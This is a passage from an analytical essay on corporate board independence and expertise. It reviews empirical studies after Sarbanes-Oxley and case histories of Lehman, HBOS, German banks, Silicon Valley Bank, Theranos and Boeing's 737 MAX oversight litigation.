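Some companies complied without replacing anyone, because the new definition of independence let them reclassify directors they had previously counted as insiders or affiliates. The finance scholar Donald Bowen used these companies as a comparison group, since their boards became more independent in law while the directors' relationships with the chief executive stayed much the same. He describes the test in *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

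Bowen found that companies that only relabelled their existing directors significantly outperformed those that had to replace directors, and he argues that chance largely determined which group a company fell into. If chief executives had captured the old boards, the companies that replaced directors should have done better. Bowen concludes that the old boards had mostly suited their companies, and that the departing insiders took valuable knowledge with them.

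The share of investment going to research and acquisitions was also 28.3 percent higher at the companies that kept their directors. This is harder to interpret. Directors who don't understand a research programme may wrongly refuse to fund it, but refusing an acquisition is good monitoring if the chief executive wants it mainly to run a bigger company.

Bowen's comparison is a clever way to separate formal from effective independence, but it measures the effect of having to replace directors, which includes the time newcomers need to learn the business. A board that chose its independent directors carefully and kept them for ten years might do better than one that had to find several in a hurry.

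### Dismissals after the reforms

Guo and Masulis used the same rules to revisit Weisbach's question, studying forced departures of chief executives at 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. Companies that did not comply in 2001 were on average smaller and had more volatile share prices, so Guo and Masulis matched them with compliant companies in the same industry that had a similar estimated likelihood of not complying.

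They then compared two changes. Let *A* be how strongly poor results raise the chance of dismissal at the companies that had to change their boards, and *B* the same thing at companies that already complied. The effect of the rule is

(*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before).

Enron and WorldCom had made every board more nervous, which could have increased dismissals at all companies. Unless the second change is subtracted, such an increase would look like an effect of the new directors.

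Guo and Masulis consider a company whose share return drops from the 75th percentile of the sample to the 25th. Before the rules, such a drop raised the chance of a forced dismissal by 1.5 percentage points at companies without a majority of independent directors. After the rules, this increase grew by 2.4 points more at those companies than at companies that already complied. When they measured performance by operating profit, the corresponding figures were 0.4 and 2 points. Forced dismissals remained rare, but these boards had become considerably more responsive to bad results.

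An entirely independent committee for nominating directors also made dismissals more responsive to performance, even at companies that already had an independent majority on the board. The effect was larger where the chief executive had previously sat on the committee. Independent audit and pay committees had no significant effect on dismissals. This fits Hermalin and Weisbach's model, in which a chief executive weakens the board by influencing who joins it. Earlier studies that looked only at the whole board may have credited it with the nominating committee's effect, because 95 percent of the companies without an independent majority had also lacked an independent nominating committee.

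Guo and Masulis also cite two studies that reached similar conclusions with other methods. Dahya and colleagues found that dismissals became more sensitive to results at British companies that adopted the Cadbury recommendations on boards, but companies could decline to adopt them, so endogeneity is again a problem. Knyazeva and colleagues used differences in how many suitable director candidates lived near a company. They found that independence made dismissals more responsive to results and improved performance, but they left out the largest quarter of companies, which can recruit directors from further away.

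By contrast, Dah and Hurst (2016), in *Board composition, CEO turnover and firm value*, report that after Sarbanes-Oxley, boards dominated by independent directors were less likely to remove a chief executive for poor performance. They also found that changes in board composition were associated with lower company value. Guo and Masulis's finding that boards dismissed chief executives more readily deserves more weight, because their comparison removes trends that affected all companies and the result held up under many checks. However, they do not show that boards dismissed the right people.

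### What investors lose when a director dies

Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, studied sudden deaths of directors, another event that changes a board for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. If investors thought a director was valuable, the share price should fall when that director dies.

For a draft of the study two years earlier, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008) searched more than 5,000 newspaper articles and 2,000 company filings and found 698 directors who had died between 1994 and 2007. They kept deaths from heart attacks, strokes and accidents, along with others that the reports called sudden. They left out deaths from cancer, suicide and complications of surgery, because investors may have known that the director was ill. The draft counted 270 deaths as sudden, and the final study uses 229.

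Of those 229 directors, 108 were independent. Their deaths lowered the share price by 0.85 percent on average, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). That is about $35 million for the average company in the study, which was worth $4 billion. The fall was larger if the director chaired the board, sat on the audit committee or held the swing vote between independent directors and the others.

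The price fall was smaller for directors who seemed less independent in practice. If the current chief executive had appointed the director, the price reaction was 1.8 percentage points higher, more than twice the average fall. Investors therefore seem to have seen little or no loss in the death of many of these directors, although they had passed the same formal test of independence. The reaction was also 0.16 percentage points less negative for each year a director had served. Nguyen and Nielsen interpret long service as a sign of closeness to management, but a director who had served for fifteen years may also have been about to retire.

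When a director dies, the share price could fall because the company has lost a talented person, whether or not that person was independent. To address this, Nguyen and Nielsen compared how different companies' shares reacted to the death of the same director. They could do this because some of the 229 directors sat on more than one board, holding 279 seats in total. Independence still had value after they allowed for the director's abilities.

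Network connections may matter at least as much. *Powerful Independent Directors* ranks directors by how central they are in the business world's social network, and finds that only the sudden deaths of well-connected independent directors significantly reduced shareholder value. The paper attributes this to their better access to information and greater credibility when they challenge a chief executive. If that is right, the average fall of 0.85 percent mostly reflects a minority of directors.

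All of this evidence measures the opinions of investors, who do not see what directors do in board meetings. Their reaction to a director's death also concerns only that one director on an existing board. Nguyen and Nielsen caution that adding more independent directors might not always help, since insiders have knowledge that independent directors lack.

### Directors with too many seats

The best-connected directors often sit on several boards, which leaves less time for each. Alces reports that directors of the largest multinationals spend 17 hours a month on board work. At that rate, three seats would take about 51 hours a month, usually on top of a full-time job.

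Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, studied 508 large American industrial companies between 1989 and 1995. They called an outside director busy if he or she held at least three directorships, and a board busy if at least half its outside directors were. About a fifth of the boards were busy.

Companies with busy boards had slightly lower market values relative to their assets, and their return on assets was about 0.24 percentage points lower, which Fich and Shivdasani acknowledge is not large. The effect on dismissals was more striking. Boards dominated by outsiders were more likely than boards dominated by insiders to remove a chief executive after poor results, but only if most of the outsiders were not busy.

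Share prices also tended to rise when a busy director left. In December 2000, news came that Elaine Chao would join President Bush's cabinet, which required her to leave six boards. The six companies' shares gained an average of 3.8 percent over two days, after adjusting for the market. Fich and Shivdasani caution that investors may have been pleased to have a friend in the government.

The definition of a busy board affects the results. In 1993, Host Marriott's four outside directors held an average of 3.5 seats, and Gannett's five held 3.4. Only Host Marriott counts as having a busy board, because two of its four outside directors held three or more seats, compared with two of Gannett's five. When Fich and Shivdasani used the average number of seats instead, they found no significant relation with market value, as Ferris and colleagues had found earlier. They argue that the average is misleading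 because one person with nine seats can raise it a great deal. That's reasonable, but their finding is less secure because it depends on how a busy board is defined.

Fich and Shivdasani cite Beasley's finding that accounting fraud was more likely at companies whose outside directors held more seats on other boards, but they do not recommend a limit on seats, partly because a limit would weaken the reputational incentive that Fama and Jensen described.

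### Independence from what?

The law professor Usha Rodrigues argues that independence helps with specific conflicts of interest and does little elsewhere. Much of the evidence fits her argument. The reforms had their clearest effect on the dismissal of chief executives, who have a personal interest in keeping their jobs. Deciding which products to develop or which markets to enter mostly requires knowledge, which may be why average performance did not clearly improve.

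The rules also did not reduce chief executives' pay, although independent directors should be useful here because no chief executive is impartial about pay. Guo and Masulis cite work by Guthrie and colleagues, who found that the rule on independent majorities had no effect on chief executives' total pay, and that companies forced to adopt an independent pay committee went on to pay them more. One possible explanation is that chief executives wanted compensation for a greater risk of losing their jobs.

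Rodrigues is more doubtful about the value of independent directors in hostile takeovers, which threaten the directors' own seats. Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen cite older studies in which shareholders of both buyers and targets did better when outsiders dominated the board. But those findings are correlations and cover takeovers in general, so they don't rule out Rodrigues's point about hostile ones.

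### Harm to people outside the company

The studies measure profits, share prices, investment, pay, fraud and dismissals, but none measures harm to the public. Most also depend on data that only listed companies produce. Adams and colleagues limited their survey to listed companies for that reason, and noted that research on nonprofit boards was less developed.

Suppose a company's product has a hidden defect that would cause $1 billion of harm, for which the company would pay $100 million in compensation. Its board learns of the defect and spends $200 million to fix it. This spares the public $900 million of uncompensated harm but leaves shareholders $100 million worse off, so the board's decision would look like a failure in a study of profits or share prices.

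Dismissals can mislead in the same way. Guo and Masulis treat a board as a better monitor if it is more likely to remove the chief executive when results are poor. A board that removed a successful chief executive for concealing a danger would weaken the link between poor results and dismissal, so it would look like a worse monitor.

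## Banks in 2008 and Theranos: how much directors' expertise helps

When American companies had to add independent directors after 2002, those that outsiders found hard to understand seemed to do worse. An obvious remedy is to choose directors who already know the business. The banks that failed in 2008 are a good test of this because their loans and securities were hard for outsiders to judge, and official inquiries later recorded in detail what their directors knew.

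### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, then the fourth-largest American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. Two years earlier it had set out to grow faster by keeping more property and other risky assets on its own books, and its directors supported the plan. Lehman depended heavily on short-term loans, so it could fail within days if lenders lost confidence.

Ten of Lehman's eleven directors were outsiders. Four had run IBM, Vodafone, Sotheby's and the broadcaster Telemundo. Thomas Cruikshank, who chaired the audit committee, had run the oil-services company Halliburton. In *Board at Lehman*, a column for the magazine Euromoney, Hofman recalled that when she looked at the board in 2006, half its members were in their seventies and few had relevant experience. A former theatrical producer and a retired rear admiral sat on the finance and risk committee.

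That description is a little unfair. The producer, Roger Berlind, had helped found a Wall Street brokerage in 1960, and the committee's chairman, Henry Kaufman, had been one of the best-known economists on Wall Street when he worked at Salomon Brothers. But both had left those firms by 1990, before most of the mortgage securities that hurt Lehman existed. The only director who had recently run a bank, Jerry Grundhofer, joined five months before the bankruptcy.

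The finance and risk committee met only twice in 2006 and twice in 2007, as Wood reported from a congressional hearing in *An oversight oversight*. Cruikshank (2010), however, said in *Statement By Thomas H. Cruikshank To House Financial Services Committee* that the board and its committees had met more than 80 times between the start of 2007 and the bankruptcy, including six days in a row in July 2008. Both accounts can be right, since the 80 meetings include those of every committee and cover several months of crisis.

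Cruikshank listed more than a dozen presentations the directors had heard, on subprime mortgages, commercial property, liquidity and other risks. They "took great comfort" from management's reports about its risk controls, which involved a department of about 250 people. The auditor, Ernst & Young, raised no red flags. Management also told the board that the Securities and Exchange Commission considered Lehman a model participant in its supervision programme. Much of the directors' comfort therefore came from the managers they were supposed to oversee, and they needed enough knowledge of their own to question what those managers told them.

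Some of the information Lehman's directors received was wrong. They heard that the bank's liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets it could use in an emergency, had nearly doubled in a year to a record level. *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity*, an article on the findings of the court-appointed examiner, Anton Valukas, reports that Lehman had pledged billions of dollars of those assets to its clearing banks and others without telling the board. Nobody told the directors about "Repo 105", an accounting device that temporarily took up to $50 billion of assets off the balance sheet at the end of a quarter. Valukas testified that Lehman raised its own risk limits when it exceeded them, according to Courthouse News.

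Valukas found no legal claims worth bringing against the outside directors. Cruikshank took this as support for his view that they had done their best. But the law requires very little of directors who act honestly and without a personal stake, so the finding doesn't show that Lehman's directors understood the bank. An experienced bank treasurer might have asked how much of the liquidity pool Lehman was free to use, though management might not have answered truthfully.

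### HBOS

HBOS, formed by the 2001 merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, turned to the Bank of England for emergency loans on October 1, 2008. Its business was simpler than Lehman's. Andrew Bailey called HBOS "at root a simple bank" in his foreword to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official inquiry by Britain's two financial regulators, the FCA and PRA. It had lent too much, especially to companies in commercial property, and relied too heavily on borrowing from financial markets.

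Twelve non-executive directors, the British term for outside directors, served between 2005 and the failure. Only John Mack, a former treasurer of Bank of America, had worked in a bank's operations, and he joined the board in May 2007. Two others came from financial services, one from an insurer's finance department and the other from a bank's legal and compliance department. The chairman, Lord Stevenson, had run a management consultancy. Neither chief executive had significant banking experience before getting the job. James Crosby was an actuary, and Andy Hornby had come to Halifax from the supermarket chain Asda.

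These directors also sat on the committees that were supposed to control risk in each division. Sir Ron Garrick, a successful industrialist, chaired the corporate lending committee. He said he had previously known banking "only in terms of companies borrowing and arranging overdraft facilities". Sir Charles Dunstone chaired the retail banking committee. When a parliamentary commission asked him whether an informed view of the risk controls would have to come from someone else on the board, he agreed.

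Three of the twelve executive directors in the period did have significant experience of corporate lending, but they had spent their banking careers at Bank of Scotland and HBOS, in jobs that involved taking risks rather than controlling them. One of the three, Peter Cummings, ran the corporate division. He repeatedly told the board that the division's strategy was low-risk, while the board regularly received a growing list of very large loans to companies rated below investment grade. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that anyone challenged him. The division exceeded its lending targets in 2006 and 2007, and the bank regularly raised limits when it was about to breach them.

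The bank's reports to directors made their lack of banking knowledge more harmful. The investor relations team, whose job was to present the bank's growth to the market, coordinated the monthly pack of management information. So much of the text was in red, the colour for important messages, that directors could not tell what mattered. In April 2008 the pack disclosed that 22 percent of the corporate division's credit ratings were out of date and that 60 percent needed attention. A director who had worked in lending would have known that the bank could not be confident about the quality of those loans. The board did not approve the bank's first group-wide statement of how much risk it was willing to take until November 2007. The minutes quote the board paper word for word and record no discussion.

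Directors disagreed about how much debate there had been. Garrick called it "by far and away the best board" he had sat on, but Benny Higgins said he had seen little challenge and an "unwillingness to create dissonance". Jo Dawson, an executive, thought there would have been more discussion if Stevenson had not given his own opinion before inviting questions. The FCA and PRA acknowledge that their evidence of weak challenge is partly circumstantial, because the minutes are brief.

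After HBOS collapsed, Mack recalled telling Stevenson and Hornby that he was worried about the bank's liquidity, even though it met the regulators' requirements. The chairman of the audit committee, also speaking after the collapse, said that having Mack there from the beginning would have been very helpful. HBOS had already made many of its bad loans by the time Mack arrived, so his short time there is weak evidence of what an earlier expert could have prevented.

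### The Walker Review

In February 2009, the British prime minister asked David Walker, a former banker and regulator, to review the boards of British banks. In November, Walker (2009) concluded in *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* that the main problem was how boards behaved, not how they were organised. He wrote that a major decision should go through four steps: executives present a proposal, the board challenges it, the board decides, and the executives carry it out. Many boards seemed to have skipped the challenge.

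Walker thought financial experience and independence of mind mattered much more than formal independence with less experience. He wanted most non-executive directors of a bank to have relevant financial experience. The British governance code discouraged this, because it did not normally count people as independent if they had worked for the company in the previous five years or served on its board for more than nine. Boards could depart from the code if they explained why, and Walker urged them to do so when they found the right person.

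Walker also recommended staff support and more training for non-executive directors, and said several of them should serve at least 30 to 36 days a year, compared with the usual 25. He thought a bank's chairman should give it about two-thirds of his or her time. He rejected full-time non-executives because he feared they would interfere with management's work.

His evidence that experience helps was weak. He noted that banks in the same country with the same rules had fared very differently, and attributed this to how their boards ran them. He also wrote that banks whose former chief executive had become chairman seemed to have done relatively well, but he gave no figures. Elsewhere he acknowledged that the crisis had not shown that any one mix of executives and outsiders was consistently better. Finding out whether experts would have prevented the losses requires comparing many banks.

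### Losses at German banks

Germany offered an unusually clear comparison because the supervisory boards of its state-owned banks included many politicians and civil servants. German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the managers and checks their work.

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, collected the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks. They scored each person on fourteen yes-or-no questions about education and experience in finance and management. One question was whether the person had worked in financial markets since 1990, because they thought such knowledge goes out of date. At private banks, 37 percent of the members who represented the owners had worked in a bank, and 21 percent had experience of American financial markets, where the crisis began.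 At state-owned banks, the figures were 14 and 3 percent.

They then compared the boards' average scores with the losses that 25 of the banks reported between January 2007 and September 2008. After adjusting for size, the state-owned banks had lost about three times as much as the private ones. To measure the link with financial experience, Hau and Thum estimated the equation

log(losses / total assets) = *a* + *b* × (board's financial experience).

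Their estimate of *b* was −1.083, so if a board's financial experience was one standard deviation higher (0.428 on their scale), the logarithm of losses was about 0.46 lower. Hau and Thum describe this as a 46 percent reduction in losses relative to assets, but reading a change in logarithms as a percentage is accurate only for small changes. If the logarithms are natural ones, the reduction is 37 percent, which is still large. Education and management experience had no statistically significant link with losses. This fits what happened at HBOS, where successful people from other industries could not judge a loan book.

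Causation could run the other way if a reckless chief executive arranged to have a weak board. To rule this out, Hau and Thum used only the differences in financial experience that they could predict from state ownership and the share of political appointees, neither of which a chief executive controls. The correlation remained. But this method assumes that state ownership affects losses only through the board's competence, which is doubtful. Some observers thought that the state-owned banks had no viable business and took risks to make up for low profits. Hau and Thum argue that incompetent boards had caused this weakness by choosing poor managers. State ownership could also have caused it directly, and 25 banks are too few to separate the two explanations.

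Fifteen years later, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, reviewed the research that had followed. They found that most studies linked competence with better results, but concede that this isn't direct evidence of cause. They also rescored the boards of 17 large German banks. Since 2009, German law had required supervisory boards to have the knowledge to do their job, but the scores had risen only slightly and the state-owned banks still lagged. The regulator had rejected very few candidates.

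### When experts support more risk

The list omits the most important study on the other side, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), which examined American banks. Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk, whether measured from balance sheets or from market prices. These banks did slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), found that the link between expertise and poor results in the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

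Minton and colleagues think the experts supported the extra risk because, before the crisis, it looked good for shareholders. They also tested whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve their plans, and found that this did not explain the results.

A bank's shareholders can gain from a risk that reduces total value. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 95, and the government has guaranteed the deposits. A safe strategy will make the bank's assets worth 102. A risky one will make them worth either 115 or 75 with equal probability, an average of 95. If the risky strategy succeeds, shareholders keep 20. If it fails, they lose everything, and the government must pay the 20 still owed to depositors.

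| Strategy | Value of assets | Shareholders' average gain | Taxpayers' average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 102 | 7 | 0 |
| Risky | 115 or 75 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky, then sell new shares for 10 and keep the cash | 125 or 85 | 5 for the original shareholders | 5 |

Moving from the safe strategy to the risky one destroys 7 of value on average, but raises the shareholders' gain from 7 to 10. A director who understood banking and was loyal to shareholders would vote for the move, while one who understood less might oppose it out of caution and unintentionally benefit the public.

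Real directors have other concerns, including their reputations and the risk of being ruined if the bank fails. Many of Lehman's directors and employees lost money on their own shares. But Walker also noted that shareholders can lose only what they have invested, while governments in 2008 had in effect accepted unlimited liability for the largest banks. Hau and Thum thought this conflict was probably less important than poor monitoring, but Minton and colleagues' results suggest that it matters more than they thought.

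The last row of the table helps explain a puzzling result about independence. In *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 large financial companies in 30 countries. Companies with more independent boards at the end of 2006 had worse share returns between January 2007 and September 2008. They found that these boards had not encouraged more risk before the crisis, but that their companies had raised more money during it by selling new shares. When they left out the companies that had sold shares, the link between independence and poor returns was no longer significant.

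In the example, new investors will pay 10 only if they receive shares worth 10. The original shareholders are left with 5 instead of 10, and the taxpayers' average cost falls by the same amount. At a bank without guaranteed deposits, the lenders would gain instead of the taxpayers. Erkens and colleagues found that companies that raised more capital were less likely to disappear from the stock exchange during the crisis. The independent directors may therefore have done what the public would have wanted, at their shareholders' expense.

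Walker had hoped that big investors would use their influence to improve how banks were run. But Erkens and colleagues found that companies where institutional investors held more of the shares took more risk before the crisis and lost more during it, so giving such investors more say over a bank would not necessarily make it safer.

### Whose interests experts serve

Expert directors may also serve the interests of an employer elsewhere. *Financial Expertise of Directors* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2007), a draft of a study published the next year, examined companies outside finance. When a commercial banker joined a board, the company raised more money from outside and its investment depended less on the cash it had on hand. The extra borrowing went mostly to companies with good credit and few promising projects. Such companies are attractive customers for a bank, but they have less use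 for loans than companies with good projects and no money to pay for them. Companies with investment bankers on their boards issued more bonds and made worse acquisitions. Güner and colleagues conclude that financial experts influence companies' decisions, but not always to shareholders' benefit.

Together, the studies suggest that expertise makes directors better at pursuing whatever goal they already have. A banker on a manufacturer's board can arrange a loan that suits the bank. An expert on a listed bank's board can help it take risks that its shareholders will like. Germany's state-owned banks belonged to the public, which had to pay for their losses, so a director who protected the owner also protected taxpayers. This may be why financial experience seemed to reduce losses there and increase them in the United States.

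A simpler explanation is also possible. Many German state-owned banks had almost no directors who knew finance. The first few experts on such a board may prevent obvious mistakes, while more experts on a board that already understands the business may mainly give it the confidence to take more risk. No study here compares the two explanations directly.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, the day after its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Interest rate risk is one of the oldest risks in banking, and directors did not need to understand exotic securities to see it.

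The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, led by vice chair Michael Barr, blamed the bank's board and management first. The directors had not received adequate information about the bank's risks or held management to account for them. The bank had broken its long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it dealt with a breach by changing its model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which made the risk look smaller. Managers' bonuses depended on short-term profits and share returns and took no account of risk. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022.

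Lehman and HBOS raised their risk limits when the limits became inconvenient. Silicon Valley Bank kept its limit but changed an assumption in the model it used to measure risk, which is harder for a director without technical knowledge to notice. Banks can have good reasons to revise a model, so a director has to be able to judge whether the new assumption is realistic.

Barr's review also criticised the Federal Reserve, whose supervisors told the bank in May 2022 that its board's oversight of risk was ineffective but did not make the bank act quickly enough. A supervisor has some interest in emphasising a board's failings after a collapse, but the breached limits and the changed assumption are matters of record. The government protected all the bank's depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit, and charged the cost to other banks.

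### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. In a complaint filed in March 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused the company and Holmes of raising more than $700 million from investors with false claims. According to the complaint, Theranos's own analyser could perform only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it offered, and the company ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. Holmes told investors that Theranos would make more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, but it made little more than $100,000. Holmes and the company settled without admitting or denying the accusations. In January 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

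Theranos had an unusually distinguished board for a start-up. Its members at various times included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former defence secretary William Perry, former senators Sam Nunn and Bill Frist, and a former chief executive of the bank Wells Fargo. Frist had been a heart surgeon, and William Foege, who joined later, had directed the Centers for Disease Control. But neither man specialised in laboratory testing, and most of the other directors had made their careers in government, the military or business.

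James Mattis, a retired Marine general, joined Theranos's board in 2013 and put about $85,000 of his own money into the company. He testified at Holmes's trial in 2021 that he had relied mainly on her for his understanding of the technology. He said he would have been less enthusiastic if he had known how much Theranos depended on other companies' machines, and eventually he no longer knew what to believe about the company.

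Mattis did have expertise that could have exposed one of the false claims. Theranos had told investors that the American military was using its technology in Afghanistan. Mattis, who had commanded American forces in the region until 2013, testified that he knew of no such use. But a director can only disprove a claim he hears, and Theranos made the false statements in meetings with investors and in the material they received.

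A director who had run a clinical laboratory would probably have asked which machine performed each test and how its results compared with those of a standard one, since these are routine questions in that field. The answers could have been false, and the directors could not have forced Holmes out because she held enough votes to replace them. But a specialist who got no satisfactory answer could have resigned, which would have given investors a reason to be suspicious.

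The conflict between shareholders and the public was smaller at Theranos than at the banks, because both would have benefited from accurate tests. The fraud harmed both groups. Investors lost their money, and in 2016 the company withdrew two years of results from its own machines that patients and doctors may have relied on. Even a competent director who cared only about the shareholders would have had a strong reason to find out whether the tests worked.

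### Why experts often have ties

The people who know a field best have usually worked for the company, its competitors, its suppliers or its customers. Stevenson told the FCA and PRA that he had searched for non-executives who knew banking, but that top executives from other large banks could not or would not join a present or former competitor because of conflicts of interest. Walker noticed that retired bankers often did not want to join a rival's board, and that the governance code discouraged their former employers from offering them a seat.

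Even measures of expertise can count experience that makes directors less independent. Hau and Thum gave board members a point for having worked in the trading or investment division of the bank they now supervised, since they would know how it operated, but admit that such people might also be less independent. Hau and colleagues cite a study of 479 American banks by Fernandes and Fich, which separated financial experience gained inside a bank from experience gained elsewhere. Banks whose directors had inside experience tended to have more capital and to use the government's rescue programme less, while experience from elsewhere had no clear effect. The directors with the most useful knowledge may therefore be those who have been close to the bank for years.

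A board can reduce the problem by considering candidates from below the top executive level. The FCA and PRA thought HBOS might have found a banker sooner if it had considered people with hands-on experience instead of only former top executives. A board can also choose people who have retired and sold their shares. They have fewer ties, but their knowledge goes out of date, as it had for the two Wall Street veterans on Lehman's risk committee.

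## Boeing: safety information that never reached the board

Directors can apply their expertise only to information that reaches them. Boeing had directors who knew aviation but no regular way of telling them whether its aircraft were safe. Two of its 737 MAX jets crashed within five months, in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders then sued the directors.

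In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, let the main claim proceed. Her opinion uses Boeing's minutes and emails to reconstruct what the board knew. At that stage, before any trial, a judge must draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour, so her account is not a finding of fact.

### Before the crashes

Dennis Muilenburg, the chairman and chief executive, was the only Boeing executive on the board. Among the outside directors, Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral. Others had led large companies in fields such as insurance and medical devices.

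No board committee's charter mentioned aircraft safety, and no director had the job of asking whether a new aircraft was safe. The audit committee was responsible for risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. The board had no schedule for discussing safety and no rule about which safety problems management had to report. Management occasionally reported on safety, but mostly gave good news or discussed the effect on business. Boeing's engineers and managers had their own safety reviews, but the results did not go to the board, and employees had no channel for raising safety concerns with directors.

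The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could set it off. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to it and judged the result catastrophic. Some employees therefore knew of the danger years before the first crash, but nothing in the board's records suggests that the directors did.

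### Between the crashes

Muilenburg first wrote to the directors about the Indonesian crash about a week after it happened. On November 13, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from airlines and pilots. Muilenburg assured the directors that the plane was safe. They first discussed the crash as a group in an optional telephone call on November 23, twenty-five days after it happened. According to the court, the board treated the crash mainly as a public relations and litigation problem. In February 2019 the directors considered their own investigation but decided to wait for the regulators to finish theirs, and the second plane crashed within weeks.

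By then the directors knew that an almost new aircraft had crashed, that the American regulator had issued an emergency order about it, and that pilots were complaining they had never heard of MCAS. Asking whether the plane should keep flying did not require engineering expertise. The board created a committee to examine how Boeing designed and built its aircraft only after the second crash, and set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee later in 2019.

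### How the oversight duty developed

The shareholders relied on the oversight duty, which began with the *Caremark* case in 1996. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In approving a settlement, the judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has an adequate system for reporting important information to them. He also called a claim that directors had breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

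The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and held that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million after failing to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because the bank had a reporting system and the shareholders could not point to any warnings that the board had ignored.

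*Stone* also made oversight part of the duty of loyalty. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but they cannot exempt directors from damages for disloyalty or bad faith.

For years almost every such claim failed. Then listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries sickened many people and killed three, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before, but the board's minutes mentioned none of them, according to VanHofwegen's summary of *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants.

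In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the state's chief justice, Strine (2019), rejected that defence for a unanimous court. Inspections and manuals at the plants did not show that the board itself had tried to oversee food safety. Food safety was "mission critical" because Blue Bell made only ice cream, and later cases have repeated that phrase. The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring management to report on it.

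The court also decided that W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief on Blue Bell's board, could not judge impartially whether to sue the chief executive. Rankin owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also helped get a college building named after him. A court can consider that kind of gratitude, though the stock exchange's fixed limits do not cover it.

### Why most suits fail

An oversight suit is a derivative suit, meaning that shareholders bring it on the company's behalf and any proceeds go to the company. Normally the board decides whether the company sues. Shareholders can take over only if at least half the directors could not decide impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must show this with specific facts before they can question any witnesses, so they usually depend on the minutes and board papers that Delaware law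 allows them to inspect.

Plaintiffs also have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors of an aircraft maker who skim a quarterly safety report and miss an obvious defect are careless, perhaps grossly so, but they do not breach the oversight duty. A court can find bad faith if the directors know that no safety reports reach them and choose not to ask for any.

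The conduct of Boeing's directors was close enough to the second case for the shareholders' claim to survive. The court found the same gaps as at Blue Bell, and Boeing's business depended just as heavily on safety. The court also treated the Indonesian crash as a warning that the board had ignored, so the shareholders had a claim on both grounds.

The court inferred bad faith partly from what Calhoun had told reporters. He had said the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the plane. The board's records contradicted him, and the court inferred that the directors knew what they should have been doing. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that the court had seen only part of the record and not the full transcripts of Calhoun's interviews. They settled within two months, so the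 case never went to trial.

### What the settlement changed

Under the settlement, the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, about a tenth of what the company had agreed to pay in fines and compensation to end a criminal case over the crashes. The directors paid nothing themselves and admitted no wrongdoing. Companies normally buy this insurance for their directors, so shareholders bear part of the cost through the premiums.

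According to Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the settlement also called for:

- an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board
- a safety organisation inside Boeing that reports to the chief engineer and to that committee
- extensive safety reporting to the board and the committee
- at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety
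- different people as chairman and chief executive

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. They had not recorded the removal or inspected the finished work. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn, who had since joined the state's Supreme Court, dismissed the case.

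| | Blue Bell (2019 ruling) | Boeing before the second crash (2021 ruling) | Boeing in 2022–24 (2026 ruling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee for safety | None | None | Met at least 23 times in 31 months |
| Safety on the board's agenda | No sign of regular discussion | Not regularly | At every meeting |
| Management's reports on safety | Some good news, but not the listeria reports | Occasional, and mostly favourable | Regular, including defects and repairs |
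| Outcome | Claim proceeds | Claim proceeds | Claim dismissed |

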